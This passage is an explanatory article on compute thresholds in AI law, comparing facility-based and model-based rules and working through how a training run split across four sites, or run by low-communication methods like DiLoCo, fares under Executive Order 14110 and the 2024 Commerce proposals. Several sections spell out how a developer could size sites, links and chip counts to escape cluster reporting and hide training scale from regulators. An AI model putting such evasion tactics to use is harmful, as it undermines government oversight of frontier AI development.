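# Facility-based and model-based compute thresholds, and training runs split across sites

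## What a compute threshold can count: capacity or total computation

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, set in a law or a proposed law, above which someone takes on duties such as notifying a government, testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or protecting it against theft. Since 2023 lawmakers have used such thresholds to pick out the few AI systems they want to watch closely, and they have measured computing power in two ways. Some rules apply to any computing facility that is large enough, whatever runs on it, while others apply when the computation that went into one model is large enough, wherever it took place.

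The choice between counting capacity and counting total computation may hardly matter when a company trains a model in one very large building. It matters a good deal when the company splits the training across several sites, because each site can then be modest in size even though the model is just as large.

### Why laws use computing power at all

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes data. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic these adjustments take.

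The total computation used to train a model roughly tracks what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its argument on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm.

A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. The usual shortcut, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses, is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training phase. Six times 32 billion times 5.5 trillion is about 1.06×10²⁴ operations,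 which anyone with the plan could have calculated months ahead. The model's abilities could not have been tested that early, because the model did not yet exist. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws use the measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

Heim and Koessler estimate that hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, and for a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, at rental prices they call optimistic. A limit that high therefore does not affect universities and small firms.

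*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents Hooker's objection that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. It adds that better algorithms, copying from stronger models, and more computation when the model is used can each produce a capable model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves want the threshold used only as a first filter, with closer tests of the model determining what its developer must then do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds in general as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

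### Rates and totals

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A FLOP count gives the total computation performed, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives the rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

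Capacity, measured in FLOP/s, and total computation, measured in FLOP, are easy to confuse, partly because some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write FLOP/s as FLOPS. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. A facility with a speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need roughly 100,000 of the newer H100 chips, and it could do more than half of the A100's week of work in one second.

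A cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one task, which is not the same as a data center. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, treats buildings as one data center if they are close together (its rule of thumb is under 10 km) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. Each law has its own definition of which machines count together, and that definition can determine whether a threshold applies to a training run split across several sites.

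Peak capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, which depends on the number format and on whether the figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. For the most powerful version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers, both with sparsity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data center capacity halves such figures because ordinary training does not use sparsity, which gives about 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 for 8-bit. The same chip's peak can therefore range from 989 to 3,958 teraFLOP/s, so a limit stated in FLOP/s is ambiguous by a factor of four unless the rule specifies the number format and whether to assume sparsity.

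No cluster trains at its peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and runs crash and restart. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, defines it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the chips. Reported utilization varies widely.

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 56% on H100s.
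- *Olmo 3* reports 41% for its 32-billion-parameter model, also on H100s.
- *Mecellem Models* (2026), on models for Turkish legal text, reports medians between about 19% and 21% on the same type of chip.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% on newer B300 chips while training runs steadily, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts count as well.

Even a good utilization figure tends to describe the hours when training ran well. *Olmo 3* gives a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, but at that speed the main training phase would have needed only about 80% of the chip time it took. Averaged over the whole phase, utilization falls from 41% to roughly 33%.

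### Two kinds of rule

A facility-based rule applies to a cluster or data center whose capacity, measured as a peak rate of computation, exceeds some number of FLOP/s. The company that owns or operates the hardware must report when it acquires the hardware or plans to, even if nobody has trained a model on it. Heim and Koessler describe such a limit as one on the "mere possession" of computing infrastructure, which the owner might instead use to run finished models for customers.

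A model-based rule applies to a model whose training took more than a set total of FLOP. The developer has to comply when it trains such a model or plans to, even if the chips belong to someone else or are spread across many sites. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, had a facility-based threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and a model-based threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act has a model-based threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

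Data center owners and model developers are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. An owner can therefore report every chip truthfully without telling the regulator which model the chips trained, and a developer may have to report a model even if it owns no chips.

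The two kinds of rule also differ in what a regulator could find out if nobody reported anything. Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI identifies them in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and it reads the permits that local authorities publish. It estimates electrical power from the cooling equipment, then estimates the number of chips from the power. Its own analysis suggests that the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, and it acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts.

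Unlike a data center, the total computation used in a training run is not physically visible. An observer who knew the exact number of chips at a site would still have to learn how long they worked on the model and at what utilization. For models whose developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates the total from the finished model's benchmark scores, which is of little use to a regulator who wants to act before release. Heim and Koessler suggest relying on the companies that rent out the chips, since a provider can measure how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data. This works best when one provider supplies the whole run.

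### The reference run

To compare both kinds of rule, suppose a developer has 120,000 H100 chips, 30,000 at each of four sites, and trains a single model on all of them for 25 days. The H100 is no longer the newest chip, but it is still a common unit of comparison, and Epoch AI still states data center capacity in "H100-equivalents". The example uses the chip's 16-bit speed without sparsity.

Peak capacity of one site: 30,000 × 989×10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 0.30×10²⁰ FLOP/s

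Peak capacity of all four: 120,000 × 989×10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 1.19×10²⁰ FLOP/s

Twenty-five days are 2.16 million seconds. At 40% utilization the total is therefore

1.19×10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2.16×10⁶ s ≈ 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP.

The four sites together exceed both the capacity limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the total computation limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each site alone has less than a third of the capacity limit.

That result depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use, one site has a peak of 0.59×10²⁰ FLOP/s, still under the limit. With the highest figure in NVIDIA's table, for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, the peak is 1.19×10²⁰ FLOP/s, which puts the site over the limit by itself. So a developer that splits its chips to stay below a capacity limit has to know which chip speed the regulator will use to calculate capacity.

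Splitting a training run also makes each site harder to detect. Thirty thousand H100s draw up to 21 megawatts, at 700 watts each. With Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling, a site would need roughly 50 megawatts, which is small enough that Epoch AI says it might miss it. A single site with all 120,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts.

The assumption of 40% deserves some suspicion, given how far the reported values spread. The table shows what changes with it.

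| Utilization | Total after 25 days, four sites | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP, four sites | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP, one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51×10²⁶ | 49 | 195 |
| 33% | 0.85×10²⁶ | 30 | 118 |
| 40% | 1.03×10²⁶ | 24 | 98 |
| 56% | 1.44×10²⁶ | 17 | 70 |

At the calendar average implied by *Olmo 3*, the 25-day run would need about five more days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The peak capacity in FLOP/s is the same in every row. Two developers with identical facilities can therefore fall on opposite sides of a model-based limit because one has better software or fewer crashes.

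### One site and more time

The last column of the table shows that capacity limits have a weakness even when training is not split across sites. A single site of 30,000 chips at 40% utilization reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 98 days without ever exceeding 0.30×10²⁰ FLOP/s. It can produce the same model that four sites would have produced in under a month.

A 98-day training run is not unusual. Epoch AI finds that leading developers' training time for their largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that a run becomes uneconomical only if it lasts more than about nine months, because the developer would then have done better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

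A cluster just under the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization, passes 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days and 9×10²⁶ FLOP within nine months. At the same utilization, the smallest cluster that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within nine months has about 10,800 H100s and a peak of about 0.11×10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly a ninth of the limit.

The slow run finishes 73 days after the fast one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithms improve threefold in a year, so a rival who started 73 days later could match the result with about a fifth less computation. That delay is a real handicap in a race between the leading companies, but it may matter little to a developer who mainly wants to stay below a reporting limit.

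A capacity limit restricts how fast a cluster can compute, but not how long it can run. Legislators could set the limit lower, but ruling out 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months would require a limit near 0.11×10²⁰ FLOP/s. That would cover every owner of about 11,000 H100s, including those who train no large models, and a developer could still stay under it by using more and smaller sites. If someone keeps an honest count, a total in FLOP is the same whether the developer runs one site for longer or splits the work across several. Four sites running for 25 days and one site running for 98 days each use about three million chip-days, which comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP.

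## Two ways to train one model at several sites

The four sites in the reference run can produce a single model only if they keep combining their training results. How often they do this determines how fast the links between them must be, and some legal definitions of a cluster depend on link speed.

Developers usually divide a run between sites by data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. For each batch of text, a site's chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers (one for each parameter) showing how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that batch. The sites then average their results, so each copy also learns from the data the other sites processed.

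*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work at several distant sites. In decentralized training, many contributors lend their machines and, in the ideal case, nobody is in charge. The reference run is distributed, but much of the published evidence about training over slow links comes from decentralized projects with far fewer chips.

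### Sharing updates at every step

In synchronous training, the sites average their gradients at every step before starting the next. Their copies of the model therefore stay identical, and the result is essentially the same as if all the chips were in one cluster.

When the sites synchronize at every step, they all have to wait for the slowest, and a breakdown at one can stop them all. The links also have to carry a full set of gradients at each step, which rules out ordinary internet connections for a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model of 671 billion parameters over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

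Large companies can avoid this problem by connecting their data centers with dedicated optical fiber. Kryś and colleagues point to "dark fiber", unused cable already in the ground across the United States.

Google and OpenAI have confirmed training leading models at more than one data center. Google's paper on its first Gemini models describes synchronous training across several data centers, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips. Kryś and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples, and note that the distances between the data centers are not public. Those distances could matter legally, because a definition may count two neighboring buildings as one facility but two buildings in different states as separate facilities.

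The main reason to split these runs is that several gigawatts of electricity are harder to obtain at one site than in smaller amounts at several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, although Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A company may therefore split a run without considering compute thresholds.

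### Sharing updates after many steps

Low-communication training lets the sites work separately for many steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind developed the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). One round goes as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for *H* steps without contacting the others. The copies drift apart.
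3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For site *i* the difference is θ − θᵢ, which captures everything the site changed during the round.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them. With *k* sites the average is Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second optimization procedure, the "outer optimizer", uses Δ to update θ. Simply subtracting Δ would give the plain average of the sites' parameters. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.
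6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated θ, and the next round begins.

The sites communicate only once every *H* steps, to average their differences and distribute the result. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When Douillard and colleagues varied the interval, exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9% higher than exchanging every 50.

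These models were very small, and a method that works at 150 million parameters could fail at a thousand times that size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of the method with synchronous training on somewhat larger models, of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and found about equal performance at each size.

### How much traffic the link has to carry

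Suppose the model in the reference run has one trillion parameters and each site sends 2 bytes per parameter. One exchange is then 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, sent from each site. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the average traffic is:

Sharing at every step: 16,000 Gbit ÷ 20 s = 800 Gbit/s

Sharing every 100 steps: 16,000 Gbit ÷ 2,000 s = 8 Gbit/s

The 25-day run has 108,000 such steps. Each site would send about 216,000 terabytes in the first case and 2,160 in the second.

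A rate of 800 Gbit/s is far beyond an ordinary internet connection but not extreme for a large cloud company. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the bandwidth between machines inside a cluster at up to 3,200 Gbit/s. Microsoft said in 2025 that the network connecting its AI data centers supports up to 400,000 Gbit/s. Companies of that size can train one model synchronously across sites, and they need DiLoCo less than a developer who rents whatever connections are available.

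An 8 Gbit/s link is too slow for the original DiLoCo, even though traffic averages only 8 Gbit/s, because the sites stop training while they exchange results. Sending 2 terabytes over such a link takes 2,000 seconds, as long as the training between exchanges, so the chips would be idle half the time. A 100 Gbit/s link shortens the pause to 160 seconds, or about 7% of the round. The original method thus reduces total traffic by a factor of *H* but does not lower the peak, so a developer who uses it still benefits from a fast link.

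A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, mostly removes that reason. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. In the example, the sites could send one hundredth of the model, 20 gigabytes, during each 20-second step. This would create steady traffic of 8 Gbit/s, which a 10 Gbit/s link could carry. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16, as Epoch AI reports for Streaming DiLoCo, would reduce the traffic to 2 Gbit/s.

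Legal definitions that mention networks usually set a threshold for link speed, regardless of how much traffic the links carry. The 2023 US executive order, for instance, set it at 100 Gbit/s. Four sites connected by 400 Gbit/s links would meet that threshold even if they exchanged results only once a day, while the same sites with 10 Gbit/s links would not. Switching to low-communication training therefore does not help a developer avoid such a definition unless the links are also slow.

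Slow links also delay work outside training, since developers move data and saved copies of the model between sites. Copying the 2-terabyte model takes 40 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. The longer wait is inconvenient but hardly enough to stop a developer who wants to stay outside the rule.

### How large low-communication runs have been

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, the first well-known run of this kind to train a model with billions of parameters. Thirty compute providers contributed machines in five countries on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens. Each group of eight chips worked alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before an exchange with the other groups that took one to seven minutes in most configurations.

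Jaghouar and colleagues report that the machines spent 83% of their time computing when spread across continents, and 96% when all were in the United States. Utilization, as defined for the reference run, was between 36% and 41%. The chips were therefore about as productive as in many ordinary clusters, although some links carried only 0.5 Gbit/s.

The later INTELLECT models provide less evidence about this kind of training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The project started from an existing model, and machines around the world could generate answers with a slightly outdated copy, so they had less need to synchronize. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

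Covenant-72B appears to be the largest low-communication run with published figures, measured by training compute. Contributors who could join and leave freely trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Its training compute was about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, by the usual shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each contributor trained for 20 minutes and then sent a compressed update. The compression kept only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and stored each in 2 bits, plus a record of its position. This reduced an update to less than 1/146 of its full size. Each contributor saved the changes it left out and added them to its next update. Lidin and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds per exchange with 20 contributors, while INTELLECT-1 needed about 8.3 minutes in its largest configuration for a model one seventh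 the size.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Reference run, sharing every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to 112 H100s | about 160 B200s | 120,000 H100s |
| Training time between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Link speed | 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 Gbit/s up | 10 Gbit/s |
| Training compute | 6×10²² FLOP | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP |

0G Labs (2026) disputes the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest, saying in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. *DiLoCoX* (2025), the research paper behind the press release's claim, reports pre-training a model of this size over a 1 Gbit/s network. That model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but training compute, which is what a compute threshold measures, depends just as much on the number of tokens. A 107-billion-parameter model would need about 740 billion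 tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute, so the two can't be ranked by compute without a token count.

Covenant-72B's training compute was less than 1/200 of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and about 1/20 of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Projects like it are small mainly because they have few chips. In December 2025 Epoch AI judged training over the internet to be technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but doubted that decentralized projects would gather enough computing power to do it this decade. A developer that already controls 120,000 chips at four sites does not have that shortage, so low-communication training can still matter to rules written for the largest models.

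Google DeepMind (2026) reports the nearest real example to the reference run, in which it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This shows that a large company can train one model at several sites on its own machines, though this model was far smaller than those the highest thresholds are meant for.

Large companies that can afford fast links also have a reason to use low-communication training, because it may reduce the computing time lost to failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated training on 150,000 chips, each interrupted once a year on average. A synchronous run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure spent 88% of its potential computing time on useful work. Dividing the chips into four groups that did not wait for one another raised this to 96%. These figures depend on the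 assumed failure rate, but the benefit grows with the number of chips. If it holds up in practice, the largest runs could move to low-communication training for reliability and would then no longer need fast links between sites.

### Which definitions each method defeats

Synchronous training over fiber is enough to fall outside a definition that requires all the machines to be in one building. The four sites train one model as a single cluster would, yet each counts separately, at 0.30×10²⁰ FLOP/s. A definition that adds up machines joined by fast links would still cover this run, because the sites need such links to exchange 800 Gbit/s. Low-communication training over 10 Gbit/s links falls outside that definition as well.

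Neither method lowers the total computation, and the second may raise it. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues, estimates that going from one to eight separately trained copies reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Applying the same trend to four sites gives a factor of about 1.3. The reference run would then need about 1.35×10²⁶ FLOP and 33 days, instead of 25, to match the model that synchronous training would have produced.

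That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the Google experiments with up to 9 billion parameters found no clear loss with eight copies. Nobody has published a comparison near 10²⁶ FLOP. If the penalty is real, though, a model that takes 0.8×10²⁶ FLOP on one cluster would take about 1.05×10²⁶ at four sites. In that case, a developer who split the run to escape a facility-based rule would make it subject to a model-based one.

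## The 2023 US executive order and its unfinished reporting rule

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. Section 4.2 contained a model-based threshold, a facility-based threshold, and a test for foreign cloud customers that combined the two. Splitting a training run across sites helps a developer avoid the facility-based threshold and the combined test, but not the model-based threshold.

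The wording is from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of orders and rules. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so companies had to report only once the Secretary of Commerce required it. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to impose the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

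### Three triggers in one section

Section 4.2 called for two kinds of report. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe its training plans and its protections against theft, and state who owned and held the model's parameters. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

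The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its performance on dangerous tasks, which nobody can test before the model exists. The order therefore required the Secretary to set technical conditions for both kinds of report and supplied figures to use in the meantime.

- The model clause, 4.2(b)(i), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit was 10²³.
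- The cluster clause, 4.2(b)(ii), covered a set of machines in one data center, joined by links of over 100 Gbit/s, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.
- The cloud test, 4.2(c)(iii), determined when a US cloud provider would have to report a foreign customer. It applied to a model that required more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster meeting all the conditions in the cluster clause.

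Under the model clause, a developer adds up the operations used to train the model, regardless of which buildings the chips were in, how they were networked or who owned them.

The lower limit for biological models shows how weakly the model and cluster thresholds were related. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s perform 10²³ operations in about three days, although their peak capacity is 1% of the cluster limit. A developer of such a model would gain nothing by splitting the run, since almost any cluster it might use was already too small to report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that a regulator may be unable to verify how much biological data went into a model, and that it is hard to specify how much should count when the training data is mixed.

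### The cluster clause, word by word

The cluster clause first required machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". This co-location clause counts only machines in one data center. The order defines "Open RAN" and "self-healing network" but not "datacenter" or "computing cluster", and nothing in its text settles whether three buildings behind one fence are a single data center. Epoch AI would usually treat them as one, but an owner who wanted to avoid reporting could argue that they are three.

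The machines also had to be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links led from any one to any other. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even if no cable joins them directly. Machines in a large cluster communicate through switches, so without the word "transitively" an owner could have argued that hardly any of them were connected.

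The clause required connections of "over 100 Gbit/s", so machines joined only by links at or below that speed did not count as one set. If an owner had put all 120,000 chips of the reference run in one hall, divided them into four blocks, and joined the blocks by links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, the hall would have contained four separate sets of 30,000 chips each. A developer could still have used low-communication training to produce one model across the four sets, splitting the run within a single building.

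It is also unclear whether the 100 Gbit/s figure applied to each cable or to their combined capacity. Ten 100 Gbit/s cables between two blocks carry 1,000 Gbit/s together, though no single cable carries more than 100. A regulator would presumably add them up, but the text does not require it. A fiber line between two cities also may not count as "data center networking". That hardly mattered while all the machines had to be in one data center, but it became important when the Commerce Department rewrote the definition in 2024.

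The "theoretical maximum computing capacity" is the peak rate, regardless of what the machines achieve in practice, so an owner could not subtract idle time or crashes, and a cluster not yet switched on would count in full. The clause gave the capacity as "of 10²⁰" operations per second, without "at least" or "more than". A literal reading would cover only clusters with exactly that capacity, so the sensible reading is 10²⁰ or more.

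The clause probably did not cover a training run split across sites, because its words about location, links and capacity all seem to describe the same set of machines. A broader reading is possible, since the clause covered a cluster that "has a set of machines" in one data center, and such a cluster could extend over several sites. If the 10²⁰ threshold applied to the whole cluster, the four sites of the reference run would qualify together, with 1.19×10²⁰. But this reading would make the co-location requirement almost redundant, because practically every cluster has at least two machines in the same building.

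### How many chips reach the limit

Section 4.2 of the order stated the cluster limit in "integer or floating-point operations per second" without specifying a number format or mentioning sparsity. The NVIDIA figures given earlier for the H100 differ by up to a factor of four depending on the number format and whether sparsity is counted, so the number of chips an owner could have held without reporting differs by the same factor.

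| Basis for the chip's speed | Peak per H100 (teraFLOP/s) | H100s needed for 10²⁰ per second | Capacity of one 30,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | about 101,000 | 0.30×10²⁰ |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | about 50,500 | 0.59×10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | about 50,500 | 0.59×10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,300 | 1.19×10²⁰ |

A regulator could defend the last row by pointing to the words "theoretical maximum", since 3,958 is the highest figure in NVIDIA's table. An owner could answer that the clause measured capacity "for training AI", and that ordinary training does not use sparsity. The owner has the better argument about sparsity, but that argument is less persuasive against counting 8-bit arithmetic, which developers do use for training. About 50,500 H100s therefore seems the most defensible threshold. A company with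 40,000 would still have wanted legal advice, because the regulator's reading would have covered it.

The model clause largely avoids this problem. Training in 8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster, but the model needs about the same number of operations, and each one counts once whatever its format.

Both clauses depend on what counts as one operation. Training consists mostly of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token follows the same convention. The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which supports counting the multiplication and the addition separately. If a developer counted them as one, the reference run would come to 0.51×10²⁶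 and fall below the model limit. The definition also includes an "assignment", which could mean storing a number, and counting those would push totals above the industry's usual figures.

### The order applied to the reference run

The reference run is reportable under the model clause because the four sites together perform 1.03×10²⁶ operations for one model, slightly over the limit. How the developer divides the work between the sites makes no difference.

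A developer using low-communication training would have a weak case for counting the four sites' copies as separate models with 0.26×10²⁶ operations each. After the first exchange, every copy incorporates what the other three sites learned, and the final model depends on all the operations. The reporting duty also extended to planned training. Waiting until the end of training to report would defeat that part of the duty, although the clause referred to a model that "was trained", and the past tense might suggest that a developer could wait.

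The run could still fall below the limit for reasons unrelated to splitting, such as lower utilization or stopping a day early.

No site meets the cluster clause, however fast the links between sites, unless the regulator uses 8-bit speeds with sparsity. A cautious developer could avoid that risk by using five sites of 24,000 chips, each with a capacity of 0.95×10²⁰ operations per second at those speeds.

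The cloud test applied only when a foreign customer used a US provider. If the developer of the reference run were such a customer, the run would not meet the test, because it has more than 10²⁶ operations but no qualifying cluster. The slower single-site run described earlier would not meet it either.

Splitting a training run across sites therefore freed the hardware owners from the order's reporting requirement, but not the developer. The regulator would otherwise receive a report on the chips from the owner and one on the model from the developer, and could compare the two. With the run split, the order would require only the developer's report. If the developer broke the rule by not reporting, the government might not find out.

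The order's cloud test applies only if a single data center of 10²⁰ FLOP/s performs the training, but its model clause has no such condition. Commentators have sometimes treated the narrower cloud test as the general rule. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, correctly lists the model clause among the order's thresholds but then, citing section 4.2(c)(iii), applies the single-data-center condition to the 10²⁶ threshold in general. His broader point, that distributed training might avoid requirements about clusters, is correct.

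Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* asks how many ways there are to "slice up" 10²⁶ operations. There are many, but the model clause counts all the slices toward one total. The article's example is a rule requiring data centers to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. Because such a rule applies to each facility separately, a customer could avoid it by dividing a run, perhaps into only three or four parts, and staying below the threshold at each facility. The article also raises the concern that splitting would let a developer hide the full scale of its training from the state, which is a problem for any rule that depends on developers reporting their totals honestly.

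### The January 2024 proposal for cloud customers

The Commerce Department acted first on the cloud part of the order. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. They would also ensure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar checks.

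A provider would have to file an additional report if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could let the customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal described such models by what they could help someone do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating attacks. The department would set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could update. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those conditions "may include" a threshold for the computation used to pre-train the model.

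The department could therefore have replaced the order's combined test with a limit on total computation alone. A foreign developer would then have gained no legal advantage by splitting its run. But the providers would have had to recognize the run when each saw only part of it. In the reference run, a provider that rents out one site for 25 days supplies about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations.

The proposal's definition of knowledge partly addressed this problem. It included awareness that something was highly probable, which the department could infer from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts". The law firm Nixon Peabody's summary, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), adds that the rule covered a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of such a model, and that the report was due within 15 calendar days. Renting 30,000 chips for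 six months could result in a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 25-day rental could do so only in combination with other sites, and a provider with no information about those sites would probably lack the required knowledge.

The department asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. A suitable one might be that a customer rents a large block of chips and regularly sends model-sized amounts of data to another provider. For split runs, choosing good red flags would have mattered more than the exact threshold.

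The proposal did not treat a foreign subsidiary of an American provider as an American provider. A customer could have split a training run between such a subsidiary and a foreign company. Even if there were warning signs, the reporting duty would have covered either company only if it was reselling an American provider's services.

Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reports that the department received 522 comments, some about the definition of a large AI model. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports identifying customers but asks the bureau to delay monitoring AI models until allied countries have adopted matching rules. This advice applies especially well to split runs, because a customer who already plans to use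 four sites can easily put some of them in a country without such a rule.

### The September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The order's main reporting duties began with a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September, its Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposed replacing this one-time survey with regular reports.

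By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the new limit, that it planned within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about security, test results and the model's parameters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

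The schedule would usually give the bureau advance notice. But a developer that decided on the reference run on April 16 and started it on April 20 would finish in mid-May, two months before the next deadline. This is unlikely, because companies generally reserve that many chips well ahead.

The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which is little for a company that can afford a run of this size.

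The proposed cluster definition differed from the order's in several ways.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | a single data center | no condition |
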